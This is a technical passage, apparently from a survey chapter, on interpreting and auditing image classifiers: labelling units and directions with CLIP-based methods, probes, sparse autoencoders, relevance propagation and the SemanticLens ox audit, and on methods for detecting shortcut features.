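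CLIP-Dissect's main fault is that it averages the activation map, which discards where in the picture the unit responded. If a unit responds to grass, but most of the pictures that activate it show cows in pastures, CLIP may well match those pictures to "cow". Network Dissection would avoid this mistake, because the marked pixels would lie on the grass. CLIP-Dissect also works only where CLIP does, so it may fail on specialized images, such as astronomical ones.

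### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

A single name cannot describe a polysemantic unit. Suppose one unit responds to palm trees and to wheels, and a researcher has labelled it "palm tree". When it responds to a photograph of an ox beside a cart, the label points to the wrong feature. A combination of units may do better. Let $p$ be the strength of the palm tree in a picture and $w$ the strength of the wheel, and suppose two units compute

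$$a_1 = p + w, \qquad a_2 = p - w$$

Both units mix the two features, but each feature can be recovered by combining the activations: $p = (a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $w = (a_1 - a_2)/2$. Each feature therefore has its own direction, even though no single unit responds to only one feature. This is the main reason many researchers came to prefer directions to single units.

Networks may mix features because they have more features to store than units. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions need not interfere much if few of them are present in any one picture.

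One response is to keep the unit and give it a longer label, such as "cat OR dog". Researchers look for the logical combination of concepts that best overlaps with the unit's active regions. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the usual search extends only the most promising ones at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the best combination and showed that, when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the labels from the usual search were not the best available. Even the best combination does not show which of its concepts activated the unit in a given image.

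A sparse autoencoder looks for the separate directions instead. It rewrites a layer's representation $\mathbf{x}$ of a picture as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

The $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the learned directions, which usually far outnumber the layer's units, and $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of direction $i$ on picture $\mathbf{x}$. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the remaining error. Training makes this error small while allowing only a few directions to be active at once. This limit encourages each direction to represent one recurring feature. According to Dhimoila and colleagues, sparse autoencoders are now the default tool for extracting concepts.

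Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 directions on CLIP's image representation, with 64 active for each picture. Following SemanticLens, they labelled each direction by taking the pictures that activated it most, averaging the vectors that a second, smaller CLIP model gave to those pictures, and choosing the closest name from a list. The directions received 5,363 different labels. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, produced fewer than 500 labels. Part of this difference arises because principal component analysis cannot produce more directions than the layer has units.

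Most of the 17,455 directions that were active often enough to study had low clarity, meaning that their top pictures did not look much alike. Directions with stronger activations tended to be clearer. Choosing the closest name gives every direction a label, even when no name fits. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also looked at the matching score, and found directions that fitted none of the names well, such as those for clip art, game renderings and US states. They acknowledge that the model that supplied the labels may also have spurious associations of its own.

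Bau and colleagues found evidence that single units match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. They randomly rotated the representation in a layer of 256 units, making each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network could give the same answers as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This does not show that single units match concepts better than directions found by training. Szegedy and colleagues, however, had found in 2013 that random directions were as easy to interpret as single units, and Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that whether units are special depends on the network's architecture.

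### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe works the other way round: the researcher starts with a concept and looks for its direction. To find a direction for "horse", they collect pictures with and without horses, record a layer's activations $\mathbf{z}$ for each, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It learns weights $\mathbf{v}$ and an offset $b$ such that, as far as possible,

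$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b > 0 \text{ with a horse}, \qquad \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b < 0 \text{ without one}$$

The points where the sum is zero form a many-dimensional plane that separates the two sets. The vector $\mathbf{v}$, the plane's normal, is at right angles to it and points to the side with the horses. Kim and colleagues named this vector a concept activation vector in 2018 and based TCAV on it.

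Separating the training pictures proves almost nothing, because a layer usually has far more activations than there are pictures, so a separating plane is easy to find. Researchers therefore test the probe on new pictures and commonly take high accuracy as a sign that $\mathbf{v}$ represents the concept. But a probe is itself a classifier, so it can learn shortcuts. If most of the horses stand in pastures, a probe that detects pasture will do well on new pictures where the same is true. The researcher would then report that the network encodes horses, when the probe had shown only that the network encodes pasture.

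### Detecting horses without having seen one

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how serious this problem is. They studied a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and took 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as "building", "dog" and "car". For each, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. All 148 probes separated their training pictures perfectly. On 200 new pictures per object, half with it and half without, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

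They then trained a second probe for each object without showing it any pictures of that object. For "horse", they ran the first probe on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly answered "horse" 50 times. They used these 50 false positives as the "horse" pictures for the second probe, which learned to separate them from ordinary pictures without horses. On the same test pictures, the second probes averaged 74%.

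The two probes for an object also had similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that are merely correlated with the object.

The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The false positives are pictures that scored high along the first vector, so a probe trained to detect them will tend to recover some of that vector, whatever it represents. Some false positives may also share real features with the object, as a donkey does with a horse. The accuracy figure is more convincing, because it shows that a probe trained without any examples of its concept can come within seven points of the usual result. An accuracy of 81% is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found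 the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy, and the table gives two of them for several kinds of probe. The first, hard accuracy, is accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds they replaced at random. The second is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from the object's region. To compute it, they split the sum $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$ into contributions from each location in the picture and kept the positive ones.

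| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained to match object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every location | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Object outlines, same weights at every location | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary probe's accuracy falls almost to chance when the background changes. The probes trained on outlines do worse on normal pictures but better on the altered ones, and using the same weights at every location improves both kinds of probe. Pasting the objects onto new backgrounds may cause part of this drop, as it did in ImageNet-9, but this test has no equivalent of Mixed-Same to measure how much. The network may also encode an object less clearly against a strange background, in which case no probe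 could recover it fully. Hard accuracy is therefore better for comparing probes on the same pictures than for judging one probe on its own.

The third measure, robustness, is how little the activations move along $\mathbf{v}$ when the picture changes but the object stays in place, as when the picture is flipped. For a change $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ in the activations and a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the score is one minus the average of $|\mathbf{v} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{z}| / \|\Delta\mathbf{z}\|$. Every probe scored above 0.9, even when the change was a new background. These high scores are weak evidence of robustness, because two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so even a meaningless vector would score close to 1.

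Looking at where the evidence lies can expose particular shortcuts. Many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. For "car", the ordinary vector seemed to respond to roads and vegetation as well as to cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the part it shared with the false-positive vector:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{cured}} = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}_{\text{fp}} \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{fp}}$$

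After the removal, roads and vegetation were much fainter in synthetic images designed to activate the vector. But such images can mislead, and the removal may also take away legitimate features that both vectors shared.

### A linear map into CLIP's space

Collecting example pictures for every concept is slow work. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, replaced them with a phrase. They passed ImageNet pictures through both a classifier and CLIP, and trained a single linear layer to predict CLIP's representation from the classifier's:

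$$W f(x) + c \approx g(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's representation of picture $x$, $g(x)$ is CLIP's, and $W$ and $c$ are learned. Once they are learned, any phrase can serve as a concept, because CLIP's text encoder puts it in the same space as the mapped pictures. For the phrase "in a tree", the ImageNet classes with the highest average similarity were ones that often appear in trees. Within those classes, the most similar pictures showed the tree prominently and the least similar ones had no tree.

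Moayeri and colleagues also tested the map on RIVAL10, a set of pictures labelled for 28 attributes. On average, the similarity score for an attribute was higher for a picture with the attribute than for one without it about 80% of the time. A linear classifier using only these 28 scores classified 93.8% of pictures correctly, close to the 94.5% achieved with the true attribute labels.

The main fault is that the map may add concepts that the classifier does not encode. Suppose a classifier encodes pasture but not cows, and four in five of the pasture pictures used to train the map contain a cow. The best prediction of CLIP's representation for a pasture then leans heavily towards "cow", so the mapped picture will be similar to the word "cow" even though the classifier has no feature for cows. The 93.8% doesn't rule this out, since attributes that the map infers from others that usually appear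 with them can still predict the class. In experiments with sparse autoencoders, Dhimoila and colleagues also found that good translation between two models' representations did not reliably make their concepts match.

### Testing automatic labels

Hidden units have no official names, so a label can only be tested against the unit's behaviour. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, did this with generated images. If the label is "steam train", an image generator produces pictures of steam trains, and the researcher compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score, called AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph does:

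$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j]$$

The $a_i$ are the activations on the $n$ control photographs, and the $b_j$ are the activations on the $m$ generated pictures. A useless label scores about 0.5. In final layers, where the correct label is known, true class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones scored 0.44 to 0.49.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on the second-to-last layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's average score for each network was between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which trains a model to caption the pictures that activate a unit most, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN because it often produced vague labels such as "white areas", which are hard to draw with an image generator. Labels were generally less accurate in earlier layers.

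A high score of this kind does not guarantee a good label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. Given six pictures, the unit is active on the two dogs and the cat, but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
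| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, a person who looks only at the pictures that activate it would accept "animal", which is too broad, as readily as "pet". Tests that use only pictures fitting the label can accept a label that is too narrow. CoSy can make this mistake because generated dogs should activate the unit as strongly as generated pets do, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". Intersection over union gives the top score only to "pet".

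The paper turns this into two checks. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures, including intersection over union and correlation, passed both checks. CoSy's two scores, AUC and the difference between average activations, failed.

The choice of measure can considerably change how good a method looks. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a labeller in which a language model proposes a label, an image generator produces images of it, and the unit's activation on those images guides the next proposal. For one unit, the labels progressed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE searches with the same image generator that CoSy uses for scoring,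 and its AUC fell when it searched with a different one, though it was still higher than the other methods' AUCs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also correlated each unit's activations on real photographs with how well the photographs matched the label according to SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. LINE still had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Errors in SigLIP's matching may explain some of the shortfall. Even so, a label can score close to perfect on generated pictures while predicting very little of the unit's behaviour on real photographs. The AUC also varies between studies. On the same layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 in the test by Kopf and colleagues and 0.87 in the test by Zaigrajew and colleagues, which used a different sample of units. A small lead in AUC is therefore weak evidence that one method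 is better than another.

Human raters can replace SigLIP, but they make mistakes and cost money. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of 13% among online raters. For a rare concept, this is enough to ruin the result. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly report about 44 lizards and wrongly report about 6,500. Several raters help, but less than one might expect. If 1% of pictures contain the concept and three independent raters all report it, the odds that it is there are

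$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^3 \approx 3$$

or about three to one. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of calculation to combine ratings, and chose pictures that were likely to affect the correlation most instead of having people rate them all. This cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The best labels overall came from Linear Explanations, a method that describes a unit by a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It did better than recent methods in which a language model writes the description.

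## Audits against a list of expected features

Judging a classifier from its labelled units requires knowing which classes each unit affects and whether its concept is a proper reason for any of them. To check both, a researcher using SemanticLens, the method behind the ox list mentioned earlier, lists expected and spurious features for a class. The method then compares every unit in a layer with both lists and estimates how much each unit contributed to the class score. Unlike a probe or TCAV, this comparison also finds units that match nothing on either list.

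### From image patches to alignment scores

Dreyer and colleagues build the comparison in five steps:

1. Run a collection of pictures through the classifier and keep the 30 that activate a given unit most.
2. Crop each picture to the part that made the unit respond, leaving out pixels that contributed less than 1% as much as the strongest pixel.
3. Pass the crops through the image encoder of a CLIP model and average the resulting vectors.
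4. Pass each listed phrase through CLIP's text encoder and measure its cosine similarity to the average. Subtract the similarity of an empty phrase, such as "an image of" with nothing after it.
5. Estimate the unit's relevance to the class.

For unit $k$ with crops $\mathcal{E}_k$ and CLIP image encoder $g$, the average is

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} g(x)$$

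and the unit's alignment score for the expected list is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{expected}} \big[\, s(t, \vartheta_k) - s(t_0, \vartheta_k) \,\big]$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $t$ is the vector of a listed phrase and $t_0$ is the vector of the empty phrase. The score for the spurious list, $a_k^{\text{spur}}$, has the same form.

Averaging removes details peculiar to single pictures. If all 30 crops show a palm tree but the sky and buildings behind it vary, the average mainly reflects the palm tree. Cropping addresses the fault described earlier in CLIP-Dissect, which ignores where in the picture a unit responded. The subtraction is necessary because any picture has some similarity to any phrase. A positive score means that a phrase fits the crops better than no description.

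Suppose that a unit's 30 crops mostly show palm trees and that the empty phrase has a similarity of 0.20 to the crops' average.

| Phrase | List | Similarity | After subtracting 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curved horns | expected | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| wide muzzle | expected | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| large muscular body | expected | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| palm tree | spurious | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| cart | spurious | 0.22 | 0.02 |
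| watermark | spurious | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The score for each list is the highest value on it, so the unit scores −0.01 for expected features and 0.09 for spurious ones, which means it encodes something spurious for "ox". A unit can also score above zero on both lists. If it scores above zero on neither, Dreyer and colleagues call its concept unexpected and look at the crops themselves.

### Dividing a score among units and pixels

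The palm tree unit is harmless if the "ox" score does not depend on it. SemanticLens estimates this with relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each one contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. In its basic form, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

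Here $R_j$ is the relevance of a unit in one layer, and $R_i$ is the relevance of a unit in the layer below. The activations $a$ and weights $w$ are the values the network used for this picture.

In the invented example, suppose the "ox" score for one photograph is 10. The palm tree unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it supplied 1.2 of the 10, a relevance of 12%. If two units in the layer below contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 0.8 and 0.4 of the 1.2. The amounts in each layer add up to 10, apart from small losses.

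The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If two units contribute 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and the rule assigns them 100 times and −99 times the relevance to be divided between them. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the denominator or count only positive contributions. SemanticLens combines several such rules.

It also uses an extension called concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023. At a chosen layer, the researcher sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero and passes only that unit's relevance back to earlier layers. The result shows which pixels or earlier units contributed to the output through that unit. This supplies the crops in step 2. It can also show that a harmless-looking label is misleading. One unit in the ox audit looked like a detector of long fur, but much of its relevance came from grass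 units in the layer below, so it probably responds to long-furred animals on green grass.

Relevance divides up a score but does not measure what would happen without the unit. In the toy cow classifier with weights of 4 and 4, shape and grass each get half the relevance for a cow on grass, yet removing either one would not change the answer. Different rules can also divide the same score differently.

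### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They listed 16 expected features of an ox and about 20 spurious ones, and ignored units whose relevance for "ox" stayed below 2.8% on every test picture. Some of the remaining units responded to curved horns and to short, rough fur. Others responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people, probably because many of ImageNet's ox pictures show oxen pulling carts or ploughs in India.

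The same audit of VGG-16, an older network, found units for carts and savanna but none for palm trees. It also found relevance spread more thinly across units. A single unit's relevance reached at most 8.0% on any picture, compared with 60.8% in the ResNet.

To test whether the spurious units could affect the output, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox. They compared the "ox" scores of these pictures with those of real ox photographs using the AUC, which here is the share of pairs in which the real ox scores higher. A person, a palm tree or a cart alone had little effect, and the AUC stayed above 0.98. When the pictures combined these features, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, meaning that the picture without an ox scored higher in about one pair in eleven. "Ox" was also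 among the ResNet's top five answers for more than half of these combined pictures.

The comparison with the VGG is the more convincing result because it tested a prediction of the unit analysis. If only the ResNet encodes palm trees as a cue for "ox", replacing savanna with palm trees in the picture should raise its "ox" score more than the VGG's, and it did so by a wide margin. However, the VGG also used shortcuts. Both networks had an AUC below 0.9 on pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart across savanna.

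Like results on composite pictures, these figures do not measure the error rate in ordinary use, and a class can appear in the top five without the classifier being wrong. The generator also learned from web pictures, so it may have added other things that usually appear with an ox cart, even though nobody asked for them.

Once an audit has found a unit, relevance shows where else the classifier uses it. The unit for Indian people was highly relevant to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw". The palm tree unit mattered for "thatch", "bell cote" and "swim trunk", and a watermark unit mattered for "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". A developer who had started with oxen would therefore have nine more classes to check and would need a separate expectation for each.

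### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 more ImageNet classes, writing around 15 expected features for each. Every class had at least one relevant unit that didn't match its list. The ResNet used snow to recognize "shovel", a child to recognize "screwdriver" and a Black person to recognize "steel drum". The last case raises a question of fairness as well as accuracy. A text search for "person" had already found a unit for dark skin, which the classifier was using to recognize steel drums.

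The headline result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a class passes only if every relevant unit matches one of about 15 phrases. Dreyer and colleagues also rank units by their highest relevance on any test picture, so a single photograph can make a unit look important. The lists are also uneven. The expected features of a red fox include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a unit that responds to snow counts as expected for foxes but unexpected for shovels. The list for a beer glass includes "cold glass touch", which no photograph can show. The audit is good evidence that this network commonly uses features outside such lists, but it does not show how many of the network's answers depend on them.

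More accurate networks with wider layers generally had higher alignment scores, partly because their units are easier to interpret and perhaps also because they rely on more appropriate features. VGG-16 scored low partly because many of its units matched neither list, but a unit that CLIP cannot match to any phrase may still respond to an appropriate feature. A low score can therefore mean that a network uses the wrong features or that its features are hard to interpret.

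### Auditing CLIP itself

SemanticLens gets its crops and relevance scores from a procedure designed for convolutional networks, and it requires units that are reasonably easy to name. CLIP's usual image encoder is a transformer, whose individual units tend to be polysemantic and therefore hard to name. In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues therefore audited the 30,000 directions of the sparse autoencoder from the previous section instead, and replaced relevance propagation with a simpler estimate.

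CLIP's output for a picture and a phrase is their cosine similarity $y$. The relevance of direction $j$ is the amount by which $y$ would fall if its activation $a_j$ were zero. Computing this exactly takes one run per direction, so they approximate it with the slope of $y$:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If one neglects a small offset, this is a positive multiple of

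$$a_j\big[\cos(v_j, t) - y \cos(v_j, x)\big]$$

where $v_j$ is the direction as it appears in CLIP's shared space, $t$ is the phrase and $x$ is the picture. The second term is there because cosine similarity ignores length. A direction helps only if it points towards the phrase more than the picture's present contents would lead one to expect. With invented numbers, let $y = 0.3$ and let the direction have a similarity of 0.5 to the picture. Its similarity to the phrase must then exceed 0.15. At 0.10, the direction lowers the match, even though it resembles the phrase a little.

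Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimate on 5,000 pictures by zeroing the ten most relevant directions one after another. The match fell faster than when they chose directions by activation alone. In the two largest models, some of the most active directions contributed nothing to the match or reduced it, so strong activation is not good evidence that a model uses a direction.

They then searched for surprises in two ways. The simpler way was to look for directions with high relevance and low alignment with every listed phrase. They used high activation as a stand-in for relevance because the search was not tied to any one phrase. Besides the clip art and game renderings mentioned earlier, they found directions for image captions, car logos and the letter O.

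The other method looks for directions that matter more than they should. For each ImageNet class, they calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each direction's relevance on pictures of that class. They then took pictures of other things that nevertheless matched the class name well, and computed

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A $z$ value above 3 flagged the direction for a person to inspect. Suppose a direction for building machinery has a mean relevance of 0.002 on photographs of cranes (the birds), with a standard deviation of 0.001. If its relevance on a photograph of a building site is 0.010, then $z = 8$, which means the direction contributed much more to the photograph's match with the word "crane" than it usually does for photographs of the birds.

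This produced over 220 failure cases. Dreyer and colleagues sorted them into four kinds and tested whether better wording would help, using either ImageNet's full class name or an added template such as "an image of". The table gives the change in AUC for distinguishing true pictures of the class from misleading ones.

| Cause of failure | Cases | Full name | Template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
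| Word with several meanings ("crane") | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Spurious feature | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

More detailed wording helps when the phrase is ambiguous, but it does not reduce reliance on spurious features. Most of the failures therefore could not occur in an ordinary classifier, which does not take the class name as input.

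Dreyer and colleagues also compared text prompts with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. The prompts were more robust to spurious features, probably because a classifier trained on ImageNet can learn ImageNet's accidental correlations, whereas a prompt brings in only those CLIP had already learned. The trained classifiers did much better on ambiguous words and on writing in images. The study also found that a trained classifier of skin lesions relied on reddish skin.

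The way they collected the cases exaggerates the contrast, though. They found the ambiguous words by looking for pictures on which text prompts had failed, so prompts were bound to do badly there. Fifty of the 57 spurious features came from earlier work on ImageNet by Neuhaus and colleagues, which puts a classifier trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage. The new method may therefore have found few of the 57 by itself.

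### Rules that a solver can check

An alignment score describes one unit at a time. One can instead state an expectation about the whole representation, such as "if the classifier answers 'truck', then metallic outranks hairy", and test whether it always holds. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, built a small logical language for such rules. Its central element is the strength predicate, which compares two concepts in one picture. They used the linear map into CLIP's space from the previous section, so "metallic outranks hairy" means

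$$\cos\big(Wf(x)+c,\; t_{\text{metallic}}\big) > \cos\big(Wf(x)+c,\; t_{\text{hairy}}\big)$$

where $Wf(x)+c$ is the mapped picture and each $t$ is a concept's text vector, averaged over several captions.

The test case was a ResNet-18 that sorted images into RIVAL10's ten classes with 96.7% accuracy. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if at least 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 rules for trucks, and the ten classes together had 522 rules.

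On real test photographs, the truck rules mostly held at high rates, except those involving text. This is weak evidence of how the classifier recognizes trucks, because photographs of trucks show metal and not hair. A network that encoded both metal and hair would satisfy a rule about them even if it recognized trucks by the road underneath.

Mangal and colleagues also used a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample among all possible representations in a region, including those no photograph has produced. A counterexample here is a list of 512 numbers that the classifier labels "truck" although hairy is at least as strong as metallic. The search takes only seconds because every condition is linear. The classifier's last layer and the map are both weighted sums, and the length of the mapped vector cancels from both sides of the comparison. If the solver finds no counterexample,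 the rule is proved for the whole region. Such a proof would be much stronger than a success rate because it would cover representations in which metal and road do not go together.

Choosing the region is difficult. Mangal and colleagues began with a box in which each of the 512 numbers could take any value between its minimum and maximum over pictures classified as trucks. Most points in such a box are combinations that no picture would produce, and the solver readily found counterexamples. Restricting the box to correctly classified pictures made the violations smaller, and dividing it into 11 smaller boxes generally reduced them further. Two of the truck boxes had no violations of any rule, but each contained only a single point. Proof is feasible, but in this study it covered too little to show that the classifier is trustworthy.

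The map is another possible source of error. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of an airplane that the ResNet classified as a ship. CLIP recognized the airplane from the photograph itself, but the ResNet's representation, once mapped into CLIP's space, also came out as "ship". They present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match exactly. The example is also mildly reassuring, because the map preserved the classifier's mistake instead of replacing it with CLIP's correct answer.

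### Which concepts are enough

In a successor to this work, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model uses the concepts. They erase concepts from the representation and check whether the model's answer changes. They look for two kinds of minimal set. A sufficient set preserves the answer even when all other concepts in the vocabulary are erased, while erasing a contrastive set changes the answer even though all other concepts remain.

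The toy cow classifiers show why sets matter. For a cow on grass, they give:

| Weights on shape and grass | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | {shape} | {shape} |
| 0 and 4 | {grass} | {grass} |
| 2 and 2 | {shape, grass} | {shape}, {grass} |
| 4 and 4 | {shape}, {grass} | {shape, grass} |

A researcher who erased one concept at a time would conclude that the classifier in the last row relied on neither feature, but the sufficient sets show that grass alone is enough for it to output "cow".

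A vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts has too many possible sets to test them all. Canizales and colleagues save time by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer. When they tested this assumption on sufficient sets, it held in 53% to 99% of trials, depending on the network and class. They prove that contrastive sets do not depend on the assumption, so those results are more reliable.

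The search can return thousands of sets for one picture, but a few short sets recur across pictures. In most of the groups studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to account for every picture. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the classification, and an audit should find shortcuts like this.

Canizales and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, mark every concept in the vocabulary as relevant or irrelevant to each class, instead of writing a list of expected features themselves. By this standard, the networks' reasons tended to be plausible, but many sets mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. For example, one of the most common sets for "ship" in CLIP was boat, sausage, wreck and sea. CLIP probably does not use sausages to recognize ships, so the vector for "sausage" presumably overlaps with something else that matters. VGG-19's reasons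 looked the least plausible, but Canizales and colleagues concede that the fault may lie in the map to CLIP's space.

### Letting a language model apply the expectations

A language model can supply the expectations, as Gemini did, or it can apply expectations that people have written. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, chose the second course. An expert writes a short description of each class, and a language model that can read images checks individual pictures against it. The audit works on pixels, without reference to internal units:

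1. Compute a map of how much each pixel raised the class score, and group the positive contributions into a few regions.
2. Show the model the picture, the regions and the class description, and have it argue whether each region covers something relevant.
3. Have a second model, or the same one again, turn the argument into a yes or no for each region.
4. Retrain the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to the rejected regions.

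One test of this approach used X-rays of knees with and without arthritis. Half of the healthy training images carried a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did, so a classifier could easily use the tag as a shortcut. With GPT-4o as the auditor, retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy.

The result depends on which model does the auditing. Koebler and colleagues measured how often a region that the auditor rejected contained part of the tag. The rate was 87% for GPT-4o, 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 100% for GPT-5, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16, 9 and 20 points respectively. This measure reflects false alarms but not tags that the auditor missed.

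Listing the expected features can be hard, since experts may have learned to recognize a disease without being able to describe the features they rely on. A map of pixels can separate features only if they lie in different places, so it can distinguish a tag from a knee joint but not the colour of a lesion from its shape. An audit of units could in principle distinguish colour from shape if the classifier encodes them separately.

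### A fallible judge and an incomplete list

SemanticLens relies on CLIP to interpret every unit, and an audit of CLIP itself shows how this can go wrong. If CLIP confuses two meanings of "crane", it could also match an expected feature such as "horns" to a unit that responds to brass instruments. Writing in an image crop could lead CLIP to match the crop to a phrase unrelated to the rest of the picture. CLIP may also have the same spurious associations as the classifier. If captions on the web often mention oxen and carts together, a unit that responds to carts may score too high on phrases that describe an ox.

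Dreyer and colleagues tested SemanticLens's labels with three CLIP models as the judge and found that the choice of model affected the scores. Averaged over five networks and three datasets, the labels scored 0.542 with the best model and 0.491 with the worst (higher is better). Without a template around each phrase, these scores fell to 0.497 and 0.435. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.588 in the same comparison, so SemanticLens's advantage is that it joins labels to relevance, not that its labels are better. An audit gives little reason to accept or reject a classifier if its result for a unit changes with the judge or the wording.

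Averaging works poorly for polysemantic units. If half of a unit's crops show palm trees and half show wheels, and the two kinds have perpendicular vectors in CLIP's space, their average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each kind. Once the baseline is subtracted, the unit may match neither "palm tree" nor "wheel". In the VGG networks, whose units are harder to interpret, adding more crops often made the labels worse. To detect mixed units, Dreyer and colleagues propose dividing the crops into two clusters, averaging each one separately, and measuring how far apart the averages are. This does not show which of a unit's concepts was active in a given picture.

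The lists are the hardest part to repair. Dreyer and colleagues labelled the ox units with some 50 phrases about body parts, breeds, farm work and landscapes. The units for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks were among those that matched none of the phrases. The researchers had no reason to call these concepts spurious and test for them by name until they looked at the image crops. A unit for red collars would also appear as a highly relevant unit with no matching phrase, and it would stay unexplained until somebody looked at its images.

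## Searches for shortcuts that nobody listed

Some researchers look for shortcuts without a list of expected or spurious features. They have a program pick out the features that matter most to a class, or the pictures that the classifier treats oddly, and then decide whether each feature is a proper reason for the label. This can turn up cues that they would not have thought to list. Knowing what they have missed is much harder, because nobody has a full inventory of the shortcuts in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

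### Clustering the relevance maps of a class

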